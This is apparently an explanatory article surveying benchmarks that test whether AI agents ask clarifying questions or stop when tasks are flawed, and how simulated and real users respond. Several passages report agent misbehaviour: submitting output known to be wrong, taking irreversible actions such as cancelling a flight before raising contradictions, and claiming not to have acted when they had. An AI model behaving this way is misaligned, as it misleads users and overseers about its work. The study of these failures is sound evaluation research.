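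Some agents recognized a problem but didn't act on it. The researchers found 20 database runs in which Claude could ask questions but pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of these, it had explicit evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway.

The leaderboard for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* later added Claude Opus 4.7, which passed 27.7% of all tasks, compared with 24.3% for Opus 4.6. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the newer model may be no better. Both models predate the strongest current ones.

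HiL-Bench computes F1 only on tasks with blockers. An agent that also asked questions on every complete task would get the same score, so the benchmark needs complete tasks as controls to measure over-asking fully.

Elfeki and colleagues also used a version of their score as a training reward, and report that this training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's precision, recall and pass rate. Each relevant question added 0.3 to the reward and each irrelevant one subtracted 0.1, so asking a question raised the reward on average if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A developer whose users dislike interruptions would want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

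### Pairs that should and should not proceed

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one version of each pair, which serves as a control. The other version has a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, the change might remove a necessary detail or make two records conflict.

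An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always stops therefore scores 0, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. In the example above, the agent that always asks would score 0, and the selective one would score between 40% and 60%, depending on whether its mistakes fall on the same pairs. However, the measure penalizes needless questions heavily, since a five-second interruption counts as a complete failure.

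None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but Gemini did better on tasks it should have carried out (90.5% to Opus's 76.5%), while Opus did better on tasks where it should have stopped (79.0% to Gemini's 65.4%). The 17 models' published scores average 51% for pairs with a missing detail and 39% for pairs with an ambiguous action, which fits earlier evidence that ambiguity is harder to notice. A refusal counts as much as a question in these scores, so they don't measure how often the models asked.

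The scoring also covers the agent's recorded actions, since its final message can be misleading. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it carried out the action or delivered the result and then wrote as though it had not. Scoring based only on the final message would have counted those runs as successes.

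*DRIFT-BENCH* covers requests with false assumptions, such as a request to update a report that doesn't exist, as well as requests with missing details or ambiguous wording. The agent can question simulated users with different personas. In some environments it can inspect the current state directly, while in others it depends on what its tools return. Flawed requests lowered performance substantially, and agents sometimes took risky actions instead of asking. How much clarification helped depended on the persona and the kind of flaw, so a test with one kind of user may not predict how an agent will do with another.

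### Whether the answer could change the decision

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses optimization software to identify questions whose answers would not change the best action. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. The agent has incomplete records, and an operator knows facts missing from them, such as a 10:00 return deadline for one vehicle.

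A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. An agent that doesn't know whether fact *h* holds has to choose one plan *x* for two possible situations, and the cost of not knowing is the regret

Δ(*h*) = min over *x* of max{loss of *x* if *h* is false, loss of *x* if *h* is true}

The software finds the safest plan and calculates how badly that plan could still turn out. In the running example, suppose a report on the wrong quarter has a loss of 1 and a report that covers both quarters has a loss of 0.2, whichever quarter the user meant. The safest choice is to cover both, so the regret is 0.2. If the regret is 0, one plan is best in both situations, so asking the question can't lead to a better one. Unlike the value of information, regret requires no probabilities, but this means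 it can be large even when *h* is very unlikely.

In a candy-blending task, the maximum profit is $2,800. If the agent used an outdated price for glucose syrup, it would expect $3,250 but choose the same blend as it would with the current price, so asking about that price is worth nothing. An outdated price for maltose would lead it to choose a different blend, with a regret of 0.093.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles, the first vehicle's return time has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, and 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts.

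To test whether agents recognize which facts matter, the researchers added "twins", which have the same form as the facts that matter but don't change the best plan. One twin, for example, is that the second vehicle also has a new return time. The table gives the results before any feedback on the plan. "Complete" means the agent received all the facts at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Loss when asking | Loss when complete |
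|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly with complete information, so its losses came mainly from facts it hadn't obtained. Overall, it learned relevant facts only slightly more often than twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, so asking many questions didn't mean it chose them well. Each model attempted each task once, and the margins of error are wide enough that even this slight overall preference for relevant facts is uncertain.

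Tang, Fan and colleagues score the first plan separately because an agent also learns from having a plan rejected. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after at most two revisions. Scoring only the final plan would have given it credit for trial and error.

The operator answers questions about specific objects, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", but not general ones, such as "Are there any other constraints?" This rule stops an agent from collecting every fact with one question. But the general question is a sensible one to ask, and a real dispatcher would probably answer it, so the benchmark may make agents look less capable than they would be with a cooperative colleague.

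### Whether simulated users answer like people

Other simulated users are too helpful. Suppose a request leaves out the quarter, the currency and the layout, and the agent asks only about the quarter. If the user answers only that question and the agent has an even chance of guessing each of the other two details, it has a 25% chance of getting everything right. A simulated user who also volunteers the currency and the layout raises that to 100%, so the agent gets credit for three questions after asking one. Huang and colleagues' estimate for runs without replies has the same weakness.

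Tang, Fan and colleagues cite several comparisons of simulated and real users, which found that the simulated users were too cooperative and inflated agents' success. Their own results are more mixed. In 79 sessions, 19 people played the operator for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 22 tasks. The researchers then replaced the people with a language model that had a simple prompt.

| | People | Simulated operator |
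|---|---|---|
| Facts disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Withheld the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% |
| First plan couldn't be carried out | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plan couldn't be carried out | 7.6% | 6.1% |

A simulated user can make an agent look worse at asking and slightly better at recovering than it would with people. First plans failed more often with the simulated operator, perhaps because people disclosed slightly more in each reply. When a plan was wrong, the simulated operator nearly always explained why, while people often said only that it was wrong. Those explanations would make recovery easier, although the difference in final plans was small.

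The researchers used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time. Across 24 tasks, the agent produced more optimal final plans with this operator than with the earlier one (20 against 17), but its average loss was slightly higher (0.167 against 0.136), so more realistic replies did not consistently lower its scores. The people in the human sessions were also imperfect stand-ins for real operators, because they weren't experts in the tasks and worked from notes, with software that checked each plan.

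Few of the other tests compare their simulated users with people, and those that do check different things.

| Study | What people did | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask2Decide | Answered the agent on the same tasks | How real replies differ and how they change the plans |
| REVOIR (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues) | Judged the final answers of finished conversations | The simulated user rejects answers too often |
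| Pranav M R and colleagues | Used the trained assistant | Training with simulated users also helps real ones |
| HiL-Bench | Judged whether questions matched blockers | The answering model usually recognizes a relevant question |

The check in HiL-Bench measured 97% precision and 91% recall, but it doesn't show that people would reply the same way. The answering model rejects very broad questions and resolves at most one blocker per question, while a helpful colleague might resolve three.

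A developer without the budget for a large human study could test each agent with two simulated users, one that volunteers related facts and one that answers only the question asked and sometimes doesn't know the answer. If the agents rank the same with both, the choice of simulated user probably matters little. Otherwise, the developer needs some sessions with real people to see which ranking is right.

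### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy

Real users can also mislead a developer by being happy with bad answers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, recruited 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before replying, and replied to the other half immediately.

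Each participant received three responses, prepared in advance and about the same length. One met all the stated requirements, and each of the other two broke one. For instance, if a participant preferred to install the lock themselves, a response might recommend a lock they could install but that would arrive in two weeks, when the instructions set a deadline of one week. The assistant always followed the preferences people gave in their answers. If it hadn't asked about a preference, it chose one at random.

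| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% |

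People who answered questions felt better understood. They accepted more faulty responses, but also more correct ones, by about the same amount. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so by this simple measure people who answered questions were no worse at telling good responses from bad. The last row most directly measures whether people missed the error, and its difference could be due to chance.

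A comparison within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence. People left the faulty paragraph unchanged 72% of the time when the assistant had asked about its topic, and 59% when it had not. They also reported the error less often when the assistant had asked about the topic (23% against 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question can make its topic feel settled. Someone who has answered "fiscal" might likewise check that the report covers April to June but miss that it includes salary data.

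The paragraphs on those topics also suited people better, because they followed a stated preference instead of a random choice, and people may have kept them for that reason. The study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a more personal answer. Separating them would require a group that received personalized responses without being asked questions. The decisions were also imaginary, so participants had little to lose by accepting a bad recommendation.

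Two thirds of the responses in each group were faulty, yet the group that answered questions was more satisfied. A developer who judged accuracy by satisfaction would conclude that the assistant had improved, even though it broke just as many requirements. Training on such ratings could reward questions for making people feel understood, even if the assistant still broke their requirements.

A developer can test whether the benefit of the answers outweighs less careful checking by counting the errors that remain after users review the work. In this experiment, people accepted 39% of faulty responses without questions and 52% with them. At those rates, questions have to cut the share of faulty responses by more than a quarter for users to accept fewer of them.

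Satisfaction ratings are more useful for estimating how much of a burden questions are to the user. Only 17% of the participants who answered questions agreed that doing so took extra effort, but they had just two multiple-choice questions per decision. An agent that asks eight open questions about a quarterly report might get a very different rating.
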